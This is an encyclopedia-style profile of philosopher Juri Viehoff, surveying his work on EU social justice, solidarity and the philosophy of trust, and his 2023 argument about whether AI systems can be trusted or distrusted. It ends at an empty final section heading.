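# Juri Viehoff: political philosopher and writer on trust in AI

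## Career and work on European justice and solidarity

Juri Viehoff is a political philosopher in the Netherlands, an associate professor at Utrecht University's Ethics Institute. In his early work, he asked whether the member states of the European Union, and their citizens, owe one another anything like the economic fairness that people expect inside a single country. He then turned to solidarity, which means, roughly, standing together with others in a shared cause or predicament at some cost to oneself. Since 2022 he has also written on trust and on artificial intelligence. Almost all the pre-2022 publications listed on his Utrecht staff page, *Dr. Juri Viehoff*, concern Europe. He is a different person from Daniel Viehoff, who writes on political authority and democratic equality. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, attaches both names to a 2014 encyclopedia entry on coercion,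 but Utrecht lists it under Juri alone.

### Career

Viehoff took his first degree at the London School of Economics, then an MPhil and a doctorate at Oxford, according to the University of Zurich, where he later worked. Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese database of academic CVs, lists his doctorate in political theory at University College, Oxford, as running from October 2010 to June 2014. David Miller, known for defending national self-determination, and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, a scholar of the EU, supervised the thesis. Jeremy Waldron and Andrea Sangiovanni examined it, and Sangiovanni later became Viehoff's main collaborator on solidarity.

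At Oxford he also lectured in political philosophy and taught the ethics of public policy at the Blavatnik School of Government. From October 2013 to January 2014 he stayed at the Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften, a research institute in Bad Homburg, near Frankfurt, according to its page *Juri Viehoff*. There he worked with the political theorist Miriam Ronzoni on how global institutions might help states remain sovereign in practice. In February 2014 he joined Zurich's research programme in ethics, where he set up and led a network on justice and financial markets.

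By 2020 he was in the Department of Political and Social Sciences at the European University Institute in Florence. The institute's *Conversations for the Future of Europe* lists him as one of five organisers of a seminar series that year, along with Sangiovanni and Philippe Van Parijs, the philosopher best known for defending a universal basic income. In each session, critics from several disciplines responded to one concrete proposal for reforming the EU. The last session, in June 2020, dealt with the ethics of European unemployment insurance.

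Viehoff also worked at the Manchester Centre for Political Theory (MANCEPT), the affiliation given on his article "Solidarity under duress", published online in 2021. He has since left, and he joined Utrecht University as an assistant professor on 1 September 2023. He is now an associate professor there. In May 2026, MANCEPT's *People* page still listed him among its members rather than in its separate list of past members, which probably explains why he is so often described as a Manchester philosopher. At Utrecht he coordinates *Autonomous agency and technology*, a research theme on whether technologies help or hinder people in leading lives of their own.

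### What Europeans owe one another

In his doctoral thesis, *Social Justice in the European Union*, Viehoff starts from a prediction that the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek made on the eve of the Second World War. Hayek imagined a federation of states across which goods, people and money could move freely. Each government would lose much of its power to restrain markets at home, and the members would end up sharing a monetary system. The federation would not take up the powers its members had lost, because its peoples would never agree on the terms. Hayek doubted that a French peasant would pay more for fertiliser to help the British chemical industry, and he thought even compulsory unemployment insurance would look different in rich and poor regions. He welcomed this outcome, but Viehoff, who wants a social democratic Union, sees it as a dilemma to be resolved.

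He first defends "pluralist egalitarianism", the view that there are several good reasons to care about economic equality within a state. One is that a society's basic economic institutions must treat the people who live under them fairly. Another is that members of a society should be able to meet as equals. Extreme poverty exposes people to humiliation, and great wealth brings power and social dominance, so society has to limit the gap between rich and poor, even if the rich came by their money honestly.

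The thesis then tests whether these reasons hold across borders. "Transnationalists" think they do. Some argue that the EU now resembles a state so closely that the same standards of fairness apply to it as a whole. Others argue that EU citizens are now connected closely enough for inequalities between, say, a Dane and a Romanian to threaten their standing as equals. The second argument depends partly on sociology, so Viehoff looks for evidence on whether Europeans share standards of respectability and whether they compare themselves with people in other member states.

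"Internationalists" give national self-determination central importance. They think member states owe one another help in sustaining their welfare states. The thesis's leading example of why states need this help is tax competition. When one government cuts its taxes on mobile capital, its neighbours must do the same or lose revenue, and no single parliament can prevent this. An internationalist can therefore support more EU economic rules for the sake of national self-government.

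Viehoff devotes a chapter to an obvious objection to the transnationalists, that the EU does not generate strong duties of equality because such duties arise only where people cannot opt out. Countries join the EU by choice and may leave it, whereas nobody chooses to be born under a state's laws. He criticises the version of the objection that rests on coercion, and doubts that duties of justice depend on involuntary membership at all. He ends by treating the EU as a fiduciary of its citizens, something like a trustee, who manages other people's affairs and owes them equal concern. The comparison shifts attention from how people came under an institution to what it does in their name. A sceptic will answer that a trustee's duties go no further than the trust deed, and that the EU's deed is a set of treaties that promise very little redistribution.

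Viehoff's practical proposal does not require a winner in this dispute. Viehoff (2017), in *Maximum convergence on a just minimum*, relabels the camps "federalists" and "intergovernmentalists" and argues that both can support the same institution, a European social minimum, meaning an income support scheme for the whole EU. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Federalists believe that only direct transfers between people in different states can cure the EU's lack of social justice.
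2. Intergovernmentalists believe that the EU's task, as far as justice goes, is to let states cooperate fairly and stay just and democratic at home while global pressure bears on their welfare states.
3. A European social minimum would send money to individuals across borders, which gives federalists what they ask for.
4. It would also put a floor under national welfare states, and each country could still build its own system above the floor, which gives intergovernmentalists what they ask for.
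5. Both camps therefore have reason to introduce it, and Europe need not wait for the philosophers to settle who is right.

The argument is weakest at the fourth step, when someone has to set the figures. A federalist who objects to inequality between persons will want a generous minimum, funded by rich countries. An intergovernmentalist will want one just high enough to relieve the pressure on national systems. A flat sum that would hardly matter in Luxembourg could compete with wages in Bulgaria, while a sum that varies with national income would leave much of the inequality that troubled the federalists. Hayek's remark about unemployment insurance applies fully here. Viehoff was aware of the difficulty, since his thesis discusses eligibility, level and funding in separate sections. Still, the convergence shows only that both camps should want some scheme, not that they should want the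 same one.

A shared currency makes the question of mutual support more pressing, because a eurozone country in recession can neither devalue nor set its own interest rate. In *Just Austerity?*, a conference paper from his Manchester years, Viehoff complained that political theorists had said almost nothing detailed about what just monetary institutions would look like. He asked what social and economic support eurozone states owe one another, and offered a blueprint for reforming the monetary union. He returned to the subject in "Eurozone Justice" (*Journal of Political Philosophy*, 2018). Anyone who says what these states owe one another must also decide whether the gains from the currency should go to states or to their citizens, and whether a state that receives money may spend it as it likes or must first meet conditions of justice at home. Respect for self-determination favours letting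 the state choose, but then the poor in a badly governed country may receive none of the money.

Viehoff returns to the split between transnationalists and internationalists in *Equality of Opportunity in a European Social Market Economy* (2019). He argues that an economy deserves the name "social market economy", a phrase used in the EU's treaty, only if it secures substantive equality of opportunity, which goes beyond a ban on discrimination. He then works out what this would mean if the ideal held directly among all EU citizens, and what it would mean if states remained the main parties.

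In "Solidarity under duress", Viehoff defends what he calls state vigilantism as a response to member states that fail to do their part. Democratic states that cooperate voluntarily may not ordinarily adopt policies that harm one another, but he argues that some duties of EU justice are so basic that each member may enforce them alone, by harmful measures if necessary. Such measures can be permissible even when EU law forbids them, because the law lacks authority to the extent that it stops states from enforcing these duties. On this argument, if one country's tax rules drain tax revenue from its neighbours and every attempt at a common solution has been vetoed, a neighbour might be entitled to retaliate.

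This is the boldest claim in his European writings, and it faces the old objection that vigilantes judge their own case. A government that wants to punish a neighbour will rarely find that the conditions for doing so are unmet, and the target may well retaliate in the sincere belief that it is the wronged party. Viehoff insists that the conditions are strict and rarely met, which limits the damage if states apply them honestly. But when a state acts alone, no impartial judge checks whether it has done so.

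### Solidarity

Viehoff's work on Europe and his work on solidarity overlapped in an EU-funded research project that Sangiovanni led. CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, lists Viehoff's 2019 article among the project's publications in its entry *Solidarity in the European Union*. The project held a workshop on the nature and value of solidarity in May 2019. According to CORDIS, the organisers sent the papers to Oxford University Press for a series on the virtues. In 2023 Sangiovanni and Viehoff wrote the entry on solidarity for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a free online reference work. In 2024 Oxford University Press published *The Virtue of Solidarity*, which the two edited.

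Philosophers agree on very little about solidarity. Normative Orders' *Solidarity: Concept, Conceptions and Contexts* lists the volume's subjects, which range from race and class to Catholic teaching and Émile Durkheim's sociology. Contributors also discuss whether solidarity is a virtue. Viehoff's chapter is about personal sacrifice.

Viehoff explains solidarity most plainly in *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He describes it as a relation in which people recognise shared commitments and act together for a common good. Empathy or identification with a group is not enough. Someone who feels for striking nurses but does nothing about it does not yet stand in solidarity with them, because solidarity includes a readiness to act.

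Viehoff describes two forms of solidarity at work. Productive solidarity develops among people who make something together that they all value, such as the staff of a newsroom or a surgical team. They adapt their work to one another's and recognise one another's contributions. Labour solidarity unites people against an adversary. They own no capital and must sell their labour, which leaves them open to the same kinds of exploitation, and they act together through unions, strikes and collective bargaining.

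Viehoff treats solidarity as separate from the other goods of work, such as pleasure, the exercise of skill and self-respect, because a person can have those goods alone. A solitary researcher may be absorbed in her work and excel at it, but solidarity requires other people. A workplace that loses its human colleagues, for instance to AI agents, may therefore lose something that would not show up in pay or job satisfaction. The argument is persuasive about productive solidarity. Labour solidarity is a harder case, because much of its worth seems to lie in what it wins for workers, and a worker who already had fair pay and a secure job might reasonably ask what it would add.

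"What is the Point of Solidarity?", an article of 2025 in the journal *Free & Equal*, contains his general theory. Its abstract on PhilPeople describes the approach as functional: Viehoff explains what solidarity is by explaining what the practice does for people. He starts from the fact that people have projects and attachments of their own and also have moral reasons to care about ends that are not specially theirs. These compete for time and effort, as anyone knows who has given up evenings to a campaign. A relationship of solidarity eases the competition. It is worth having for its own sake, as friendship is, and what people do within it also serves more general moral ends. Viehoff calls this function "positive alignment". (The phrase has nothing to do with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, on which he has also written.)

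The theory has difficulty explaining groups whose ends are bad. Members of a racist militia may share a cause, support one another and make great sacrifices for it. If solidarity exists to bring people's own projects closer to morality, the militia does the opposite. Viehoff must then either deny that its members have solidarity, which seems to settle the question by definition, or concede that the practice often has some other purpose. A text from Normative Orders, a research centre in Frankfurt, avoids this problem by treating solidarity as a "normatively dependent" concept, one that comes in many forms with many justifications and does not itself determine which form should have priority. On this view the militia's members do have solidarity, but it is wrong because of the cause it serves.

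A defender of a functional theory can reply that the militia could be a failed case of solidarity, just as a court that takes bribes is still a court but fails at what courts are for. This works only if there is some independent reason to think that the function of solidarity is moral alignment. Union members and militia members both get loyalty and protection from their groups, and mutual protection would explain why people form either kind of group without any appeal to morality.

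## How he came to write about AI

Viehoff seems not to have explained in print why he turned to AI, so one can only infer his path from what he published and when. His Utrecht University page lists no publications on AI before 2022. In October of that year he published a handbook chapter on AI and community, a natural next step from his work on solidarity. Eight weeks later, in December, he and Friedemann Bieber, a philosopher at Zurich, published an article on trust that does not discuss AI. Nine months after that, he published an article on whether people can trust AI systems. His interests in AI and trust probably developed side by side, since his first publication on AI came out before his first article on trust.

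### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to plan and act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. A climber, for example, relies on her rope to hold her. Most philosophers who write about trust think it involves reliance and something else, but they disagree about what that is.

A favourite example among philosophers of trust comes from Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay is the starting point for much of the later debate. Viehoff retells it in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023). Immanuel Kant took his daily walk through Königsberg so punctually that the townspeople could plan around it. If he had stayed at home one afternoon, a neighbour who timed her dinner by his walk would have eaten late and might have been annoyed, but it would have been odd of her to feel betrayed. Kant had promised her nothing and may not have known that she was watching. If he had promised to call for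 her at half past three, she would have had grounds for complaint.

The example of Kant shows that someone can depend on a person as they would on a clock, so the line between trust and reliance does not simply follow the line between people and things. On the usual view, trust differs from reliance in that a breach of trust warrants blame and a sense of betrayal, as well as the disappointment or frustration that would fit a failure of reliance.

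### Antonio's secret

In *A paradigm-based explanation of trust*, Bieber and Viehoff (2022) suspect that philosophers disagree so much about trust because they keep trying to define the word. They think the practice of trusting has several important elements, which together are enough for trust, though no single one is necessary. A definition built around one element will therefore exclude genuine cases of trust that lack it.

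They propose a "paradigm-based explanation" instead. The method is to pick out the form of a practice in which it does the most for the people involved, to ask what they would lose without it, and then to see whether the less central forms make sense as offshoots. Their central form is "communicated interpersonal trust", and they illustrate it with two friends. Antonio once had an affair that he finds embarrassing and has kept quiet about. He would like to hear what Betty thinks of it, so he tells her. Four things are true of him when he does:

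1. He believes that in some area of life, here the confidences of friends, he can make legitimate demands on Betty.
2. He believes that if she sees him relying on her, this will weigh with her as a serious reason to do as he asks, and that the reason will lie in their relationship and not in some further advantage to her.
3. He actually relies on her, by telling the story.
4. His reliance is plain to see, and it conveys the first two beliefs to her.

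The second condition is harder to meet. If Antonio thought Betty would keep the secret only to impress somebody else, he would not be trusting her in the paradigmatic way, even if the secret was safe with her.

Trust of this kind is useful because it enlists other people's help. Antonio shows Betty that he thinks well of her, which, like an extension of credit, gives her a motive to deserve it. His trust also saves him trouble if the story gets round, because it gives him a reason to look for the leak elsewhere before weighing the evidence against her. And since he cannot foresee every awkward question she might be asked, he has to leave some things to her discretion. Bieber and Viehoff compare this to practical authority, where a person may do better by following someone's guidance than by working through all the reasons herself. The comparison also shows a danger, because the same habit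 would shield Betty if she were the leak. They reply, in effect, that trust brings this benefit only where it is justified, and that strong contrary evidence reopens the question.

Trust also makes close relationships possible. Two acquaintances who confide in each other and keep each other's secrets may become friends, and Betty may even be grateful to Antonio for a chance to prove herself. A third use of trust is in gaining knowledge, since people learn most of what they know from others, often without checking it. Confiding also shows each friend what the other takes the friendship to be, even if Betty refuses to keep the secret. She might say that Antonio's present partner has a right to know. They would then have to argue it out, and might agree that he will tell his partner and she will keep it from everyone else.

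Bieber and Viehoff admit that other practices can do each of these jobs. Threats get people to cooperate, thoughtful gifts bring them closer, and anonymous review corrects their beliefs. They think trust is special because it does all three together and each helps the others. For example, Betty's wish to avoid Antonio's resentment is part of their relationship, but it also makes her more dependable at keeping secrets.

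Less central forms of trust lack one of the conditions. Antonio might have no settled view on whether Betty is trustworthy but confide in her as though he thought she was. This may encourage her to be trustworthy, and he may come to believe that she is. Philosophers often call trust placed in someone partly to make them trustworthy "therapeutic"; Bieber and Viehoff prefer "proleptic". They count it as real trust, but think it depends on the central form. Betty responds because she thinks Antonio believes in her, and she wouldn't think so if people never confided in those they actually believed in, just as a forged banknote passes because most notes are genuine. Antonio might instead have the required beliefs but not yet have relied on Betty, because she had to leave before he could tell her anything. His trust is then only "anticipatory", in that it makes him more likely to confide in her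 later.

Bieber and Viehoff use this to explain two disagreements among philosophers. One is about whether a person can decide to trust. Pamela Hieronymi says no, because full trust requires believing that the other person is trustworthy, and nobody can choose beliefs at will. Without that belief, she argues, one can only entrust something to somebody. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit say yes, and point out that trust can draw out good behaviour. Bieber and Viehoff think each side has identified part of what trust does. Trust without the belief is worse at aligning two people's beliefs, but it can still win cooperation, sometimes where cooperation is hardest to get.

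The other disagreement is about whether trust is basically an attitude to a person ("I trust her") or to a person and a task ("I trust her to fix the sink"). They offer a compromise in which people trust one another within domains. A colleague's domain includes keeping student evaluations confidential but not turning up with champagne. Some domains are so narrow that a list of tasks nearly covers them, but friendship is too wide for any such list.

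Bieber and Viehoff make a similar argument against the philosopher Thomas Simpson, who explains trust through a story about its origins. In Simpson's story, an original "ur-trust" arises from the need for cooperation, and richer kinds develop from it. Bieber and Viehoff doubt that any one need comes first. They also think that such stories cover only the needs of the person who trusts, not the need to be trusted, and that readers easily mistake them for history.

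The method may be circular, since the authors choose the paradigm, identify its functions, and then call it the paradigm because it serves those functions so well. They anticipate this objection and reply that they begin from common ground, such as the difference between trust and reliance, and then show that cases lacking a condition serve the functions less fully. The reply is fair but incomplete, because an example of two friends sharing a secret will naturally show the importance of relationships. An author who had started with a patient under anaesthetic, or with a depositor and her bank, might have arrived at a different list of functions.

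The choice matters a good deal for machines. A driver who follows a navigation app does not normally think that she has a moral claim on it, or that it will treat her dependence on it as a reason. Nor can her attitude be therapeutic, since treating the app as trustworthy does nothing to make it so. But Bieber and Viehoff decline to fix the boundaries of the word "trust" and prefer to grade cases by how well they serve the functions of trust, and the driver does get some practical help and some knowledge. A reader could therefore use their account to argue either that she trusts the app or that she does not.

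Viehoff later put his own article among the agent-centred accounts, which hold that one can literally trust only beings with advanced capacities for agency, such as people. He said this was because its examples all concern trust between humans. The first two of Antonio's conditions would have been a better reason, because examples alone do not show what a theory excludes. Still, he was willing to list the article among those that present a theory of trust between persons as a theory of trust in general. He had also come to see that the Königsberg example is less secure than it looks. If, as some newer theories hold, trust is unquestioning reliance, then the townspeople did trust Kant once they no longer thought about whether he would come.

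The journal received the 2023 article on 25 May, three months before Viehoff started at Utrecht, and accepted it on 12 September, eleven days after he started. So he wrote the submitted version before the move, although the article carries his Utrecht address. One footnote responds to an anonymous referee's point. His MANCEPT profile fits this dating, since it lists "Trust in Institutions and Technologies" among his research interests.

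### Harm without injustice

Viehoff came to write about AI through the topic of community, in a chapter for Oxford University Press' *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. The chapter, *Beyond Justice* (Viehoff, 2022), is the last in the handbook's part on values, after chapters on fairness, privacy, accountability and explainability. Viehoff objects that AI ethics deals mostly with wrongs to individuals, such as discrimination and violations of privacy. The objection is a little harsh, given that the two chapters before his are about power and structural injustice. But a society could be free of these problems too and still have little community.

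Community, as he understands it, is a collective good. A person can have privacy or a fair loan decision regardless of what happens to others, but she cannot have community by herself. He is concerned with community in whole political societies, above all democratic ones, and with the social conditions it needs. He allows that AI could help by giving people "unprecedented powers to control the social world", which they could use to prevent much of what now undermines community. For instance, a city might learn which of its school admission rules keep rich and poor children apart. Whether such powers are used for good depends heavily on who controls them.

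The threats take up more of the chapter. Viehoff argues that AI has already damaged community through "entrenchment" and "dispersal", which seem to mean hardening existing divisions and scattering people who used to have something in common. He then looks at three longer-term shifts: automation, the conversion of more and more of life into data, and the disappearance of the public sphere, where citizens discuss their common affairs.

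To illustrate the last of these, suppose that every resident of a town gets the news from a personal AI assistant. The assistants are accurate, keep their users' data private and treat all groups alike, and everyone has freely chosen to use one. The town is about to vote on closing its hospital. One resident has heard about waiting times, another about the cost of the building, and a third, who never asks about health, has heard nothing. The assistants would pass a review for fairness, privacy and accuracy, but the residents cannot have the debate the vote calls for because they are not considering the same questions.

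Each resident may like her own assistant and still regret what has become of the town. She cannot bring back the common discussion by switching hers off, because the loss comes from everybody's choices together. This is the best reply to a liberal who asks who has a complaint if everyone chose freely and got what they wanted. It would also explain why Viehoff thinks familiar policies may deal with some of the threats, while the most serious require new forms of collective political action to control where and how AI is used. His remedy will be hardest to apply where the damage is worst, because a public that has lost its common discussion is badly placed to invent new forms of collective action.

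### Digital work

In 2025 Viehoff brought the same concern to the workplace in "Solidariteit en de gedigitaliseerde werkplek" ("Solidarity and the digitalised workplace"), a short article in the Dutch philosophy journal *Wijsgerig Perspectief*. He returns to productive and labour solidarity, and argues that AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision, erode both when they replace human colleagues.

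Productive solidarity suffers because fewer colleagues are left to recognise one another's contributions. For example, a translator who used to argue over sentences with an editor might now correct machine drafts alone. Her pay may be the same and her output higher, but nobody at work knows what she is good at. Labour solidarity suffers because workers have fewer struggles in common and a weaker sense of belonging to one group, while managers gain control. Workers also lose bargaining power, since a strike by ten people does less harm to an employer whose software keeps working.

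Viehoff does not think this outcome is inevitable. He recommends placing AI inside human teams, giving workers a say in decisions about technology, and reviving the institutions of organised labour. The first may appeal least to employers, since many buy AI agents to have smaller teams. It will therefore often depend on the other two, and therefore on unions that the technology has already weakened.

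This line of work also has its most practical connection with unions. Viehoff coordinates Utrecht University's theme on autonomous agency and technology, which covers, among other things, who is responsible for what an automated vehicle does. Its researchers also train outside organisations and give them ethical advice, and they have a project on the digital transformation of work with the FNV, the Dutch trade union federation. Utrecht presents the project as the group's and does not credit it to Viehoff, but it concerns the same changes at work as his Dutch article.

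## Should we speak of trusting AI? The 2023 article

People say that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or that they don't trust the robot vacuum cleaner to do its job. Most volunteers in psychology experiments can easily rate how trustworthy an AI system is. Yet the best-known philosophical theories imply that we can trust only people or beings very like them. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff asks whether philosophers should correct ordinary speakers or learn from them. The question has some political importance because an expert group advising the European Commission made "trustworthy AI" the goal of its ethics guidelines in 2019, and policymakers elsewhere adopted the phrase.

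### A radiologist and her software

On an agent-centred account, trust is reliance plus an attitude that makes sense only towards a being with advanced capacities for agency. For Annette Baier and Karen Jones, that attitude is confidence in the other person's goodwill. For Richard Holton, it is a "participant stance", which involves a readiness to resent the other person for letting one down. For Katherine Hawley, it is the belief that the other person has a commitment and will live up to it.

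Suppose a radiologist works from a list of chest scans that a software system has marked as possibly showing a tumour. On all of these accounts, she relies on the system without trusting it. The system has no goodwill towards her patients and has made no commitments, and it would be silly to resent it for missing a tumour. If she says she trusts it, she is either speaking metaphorically, like a lecturer who complains that his laptop loves to crash while he teaches, or crediting the software with capacities it lacks. In Viehoff's terms, her colleagues are "trust-apt", meaning that one can correctly trust or distrust them, but the system is not.

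Non-agential accounts also start from reliance, but the conditions they add don't require the trusted thing to have a mind. Philip Nickel, who developed his account for medical AI, thinks that people trust a thing when they give it discretion over something they value and expect it to serve its proper purpose. On this view, the hospital literally trusts the system if it lets it decide which scans a doctor sees first, although any blame for a failure goes to the designers. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò require less. They define "simple trust" as a willingness to rely on something, together with a plan to do so without gathering more information about whether it can do the job. If the radiologist spends her first month rereading every scan that the system passed as clear, she merely relies on it during that month and begins to trust it when she stops rereading.

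Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, focuses more on the truster's state of mind. His examples are a climbing rope and an online calendar, which people use without wondering whether they will work. To trust something in this sense is to accept at once that it will do its part and to brush aside doubts when they come up. People can take this attitude even toward the ground underfoot, so the account is broad. But it is stricter than simple trust in one respect. A radiologist who has no time to reread the scans but lies awake worrying about them would have simple trust in the system without trusting it in Nguyen's sense.

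Viehoff rejects the suggestion that both camps are right, each about its own kind of trust, because they give opposite verdicts on the same cases, such as that of Kant's neighbours. Some people also seem to trust someone while still checking up on them, but under an account based on not checking, this counts as mere reliance.

### Choosing a concept

Viehoff proposes treating the dispute as a problem of conceptual engineering, which means asking which concept of trust is best to use, not only which one people use now. He compares this to the International Astronomical Union's 2006 decision to define "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. The astronomers chose the definition for its explanatory power, since it drew on the best theories of how planets form.

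Under this approach, critics can't dismiss trust in AI simply by calling it a "category error", a common objection that Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt made about medical AI in 2019. If people can partly choose where a category ends, critics have to show that ending it at human beings would do more good than extending it. They do have a practical alternative, since people could say they "rely" on AI and keep the word "trust" for one another.

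Viehoff thinks the choice is urgent because technology is already changing how people use such words. He cites experiments in which younger adults were more willing than older ones to attribute agency and responsibility to technology that seems autonomous. Companies would also benefit if the public got used to calling their products trustworthy. Viehoff assumes that conceptual engineering is a sensible method and looks at what follows, without defending the method itself, which has powerful critics in the philosophy of language.

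Re-engineering the concept of trust requires specifying what the concept should do, which is hard to do without favouring a side. Jones and Thomas Simpson suggest that it exists to help people manage their dependence on one another, which would nearly settle the debate in favour of the agent-centred camp. Nguyen suggests that it exists to help people make other people and things part of their own agency, which would nearly settle it in favour of his account. Viehoff therefore borrows four tests that philosophers on both sides largely accept. He treats them as provisional, much as a maker of wireless earphones might learn from a prototype that fit matters more than volume.

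### Four tests

Someone may rely on a tipsy friend for the last lift home and still say she wouldn't trust him. Viehoff thinks people need this distinction between trust and reliance to manage their vulnerability. On an agent-centred account, it can pick out the cases in which showing someone that you depend on them motivates them to come through, as Antonio's confidence motivated Betty. Al's *(E)-Trust and Its Function* emphasises this, because no one can motivate a machine by trusting it. On Nguyen's account, the distinction picks out the cases in which a person has stopped checking and would be unprepared for a failure. The radiologist has reason to care about both kinds of case, and Viehoff judges the two accounts equal on this point.

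**Explaining cooperation.** "Because they trust each other" is often a good explanation of why people work together. Agent-centred theorists can explain how such trust works by saying that people want to live up to what others expect of them. A defender of Nguyen can answer that people also need to settle on a course of action, which they cannot do while constantly checking on one another. The defender can add that cooperation is not the only thing worth explaining. People also extend their powers by handing tasks over to phones, maps and instruments, and a concept of trust restricted to agents does little to explain this. Viehoff again finds no clear winner.

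**Making sense of betrayal.** This test should favour the agent-centred side, since software has no motives and cannot betray anyone. Nickel responds by directing the feeling at the designer. Viehoff rejects this because a phone's owner who feels betrayed by the engineer trusted the engineer, not the phone. He defends the non-agential side by arguing that even many failures of trust between people don't amount to betrayal in the full sense. He is slightly annoyed when a student he trusted to come to an online office hour doesn't appear, while a violinist whose bow fails mid-concert may feel something much closer to horror. He suggests that these cases share with real betrayal the sudden reversal of a reasonable expectation, which machines can cause as well as people.

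This is the least convincing of the four draws. Surprise fits Nguyen's account well, because a person who has stopped checking is easier to surprise. But a violinist does not think that her bow has wronged her, and an agent-centred philosopher will say that the sense of having been wronged was what needed explaining. Viehoff has shown that a milder feeling is enough for someone who already accepts a thinner notion of trust.

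Distrust is more than the absence of trust. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of a patient who neither trusts nor distrusts her doctor to repair her car. Hawley's theory can explain this case because it holds that to distrust someone is to think they have a commitment and to decline to rely on their keeping it, and the doctor has no commitment concerning the car. On the non-agential account, distrust is a questioning attitude. Someone who has to use a thing she distrusts will feel the urge to watch it constantly and may become anxious if she can't. Someone who neither trusts nor distrusts it is open to questioning it or not, depending on the situation. Viehoff thinks both accounts give people useful guidance on when to be less vigilant.

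Viehoff thinks it would not matter which concept of trust a community used, as long as everyone used the same one and knew which it was. Each camp's answers support one another, so it is hard to refute either camp on a single point. He notes that non-agential accounts blur an important distinction in how people relate to each other, as the case of Kant shows. Agent-centred accounts give little help with machines, although it matters a great deal whether the radiologist merely uses the system or has built her whole way of working around it.

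### When people mix the two

In practice people do not share one concept of trust, and many could not say which one they have. The best-known warnings against speaking of trust in AI concern this situation. In *In AI We Trust* (2020), Ryan starts from people's tendency to see AI as human. He argues that what looks like trust in AI is misplaced, and that it can deceive people about what the systems can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies behind them. The usual objection is that AI lacks the qualities needed for trust. Al admits that there are counterarguments, since some people do experience trust in AI, and people also trust animals and institutions. But he too fears that talk of trust will suggest that developers share their responsibility with the system, or have none when it fails. Freiman, an AI ethicist at Toronto, warns that the social structures for holding people to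 account could also deteriorate.

Viehoff restates the worry using a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A person's manifest concept is the one she thinks she is applying, and her operative concept is the one that best fits how she actually uses the word. Staff at the school Haslanger's children attended would probably have defined a parent as someone's biological mother or father, but in practice they used the word for whoever mainly looked after the child. The worry is that people will apply the word "trust" to software while still thinking of trust as involving goodwill and accountability, and so will expect things of the software that it cannot supply.

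His first answer is that this may happen less often than critics suppose. People who say that they trust a navigation app may mean only that they no longer check it, which is not a confusion. He cites a finding by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that people who think one can assess AI in terms of trust are no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. The finding is relevant but limited, because Al's fear is partly that companies will escape blame, and they might escape it even if nobody thinks the machine is fully responsible. Viehoff uses the experiments on younger adults to show that the choice of concept is urgent, but they also count against him here, because they suggest that confusion about what machines are may be growing.

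Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, sharpens the same difficulty. He cites Viehoff for the description of agent-centred trust and agrees with the non-agential side that people can trust robots and AI systems. But he thinks this trust grows out of empathy and a history of interaction, in which people come to treat the machine as a minded other, or something close to it. If he is right, many users do take attitudes toward machines that suit people, much as Ryan fears. Asking them to say "rely" would not help much either, because they would already feel empathy before choosing a word.

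Viehoff also points out that the mismatch could be resolved either by teaching people to stop applying the word to machines, as the critics want, or by teaching them a broader account of its meaning. If neither concept is better when people use it knowingly, there is no reason to consider only the critics' solution. Some later writing suggests that their solution would be hard to carry out. In *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, Isaac (2025) writes that developers tend to use "trust" for well-founded confidence in a whole system and the process behind it, while users hear a moral word about the output in front of them. He thinks the vocabulary is too entrenched to change and wants each party to spell out what it means. This would not be simple either. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which came out of discussions at George Washington University, traces the lack of an agreed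 definition of "trustworthy AI" to four different worldviews.

### The case for distrust

Critics can reply that people keep their old associations with a word even after it is redefined. A patient might learn that "trustworthy" means only "safe to stop checking" when said of software, and still feel as reassured as she would by a trustworthy doctor. Viehoff considers this the strongest reply, and his answer to it contains the article's most original point. If AI is not the kind of thing people can trust, they can't distrust it either; they can only decline to rely on it. Often they can't even do that, because a bank or a public office has made the choice for them. Many of these systems are built and run by large companies whose aims may differ from those of users, and he thinks people in this position gain a good deal from being able to keep an emotional distance from the technology, and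 even be angry with it.

He concedes that such anger may not be fitting, since the machine has done nothing to deserve it, but claims that it may still be useful. This makes his argument less tidy, because he is now relying on the mismatch that worried Ryan and Al. People carry over associations from trust between humans, and he hopes that the hostile ones will do more good than the friendly ones do harm. He acknowledges that this is partly an empirical question and is "inclined to believe" that the answer favours distrust.

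Viehoff mentions a study by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, which suggests that laypeople are more likely to trust an untrustworthy AI agent than an untrustworthy human. He thinks this makes the question of distrust more urgent. A critic could cite the same result to argue that people already trust AI too readily, and that more talk of trusting machines will encourage them. Isaac worries about the hostile associations, fearing that stories about technology "betraying us" could lead to its rejection on a massive scale.

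Suppose the hospital's system keeps missing tumours in one group of patients, and the manufacturer knew. An agent-centred philosopher can say that the radiologist should distrust the manufacturer and stop relying on its product. She can then be as angry as she likes, at a company that can pay damages. Viehoff's claims about betrayal make it hard for him to object. If feeling betrayed by an engineer shows that one trusted the engineer and not the phone, then being angry with the manufacturer should show that one distrusts the manufacturer and not the software.

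The best answer available to Viehoff is that someone can distrust an AI system without distrusting its manufacturer. The radiologist may think the manufacturer honest and competent and still distrust the system because, for example, the hospital has changed its scanners since the manufacturer tested it. A patient may have no idea who made the software, or may face a hospital, a supplier and a model developer who all blame one another. She needs some way to express her suspicion before she knows whom to blame. But the critic can describe the radiologist as relying on the system warily, and the patient as distrusting whoever is responsible. It is not obvious that either of them loses anything by this except the use of the word "distrust" for the system itself.

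People who deny that AI is trust-apt still seem able to warn against trusting it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who holds that nobody can really trust AI, called a 2018 article "No One Should Trust AI". On a strict reading, the title advises against something she thinks is impossible. But readers easily understand it as a warning, which suggests that the agent-centred camp can usefully employ the negative vocabulary too.

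### Trust as a message to designers

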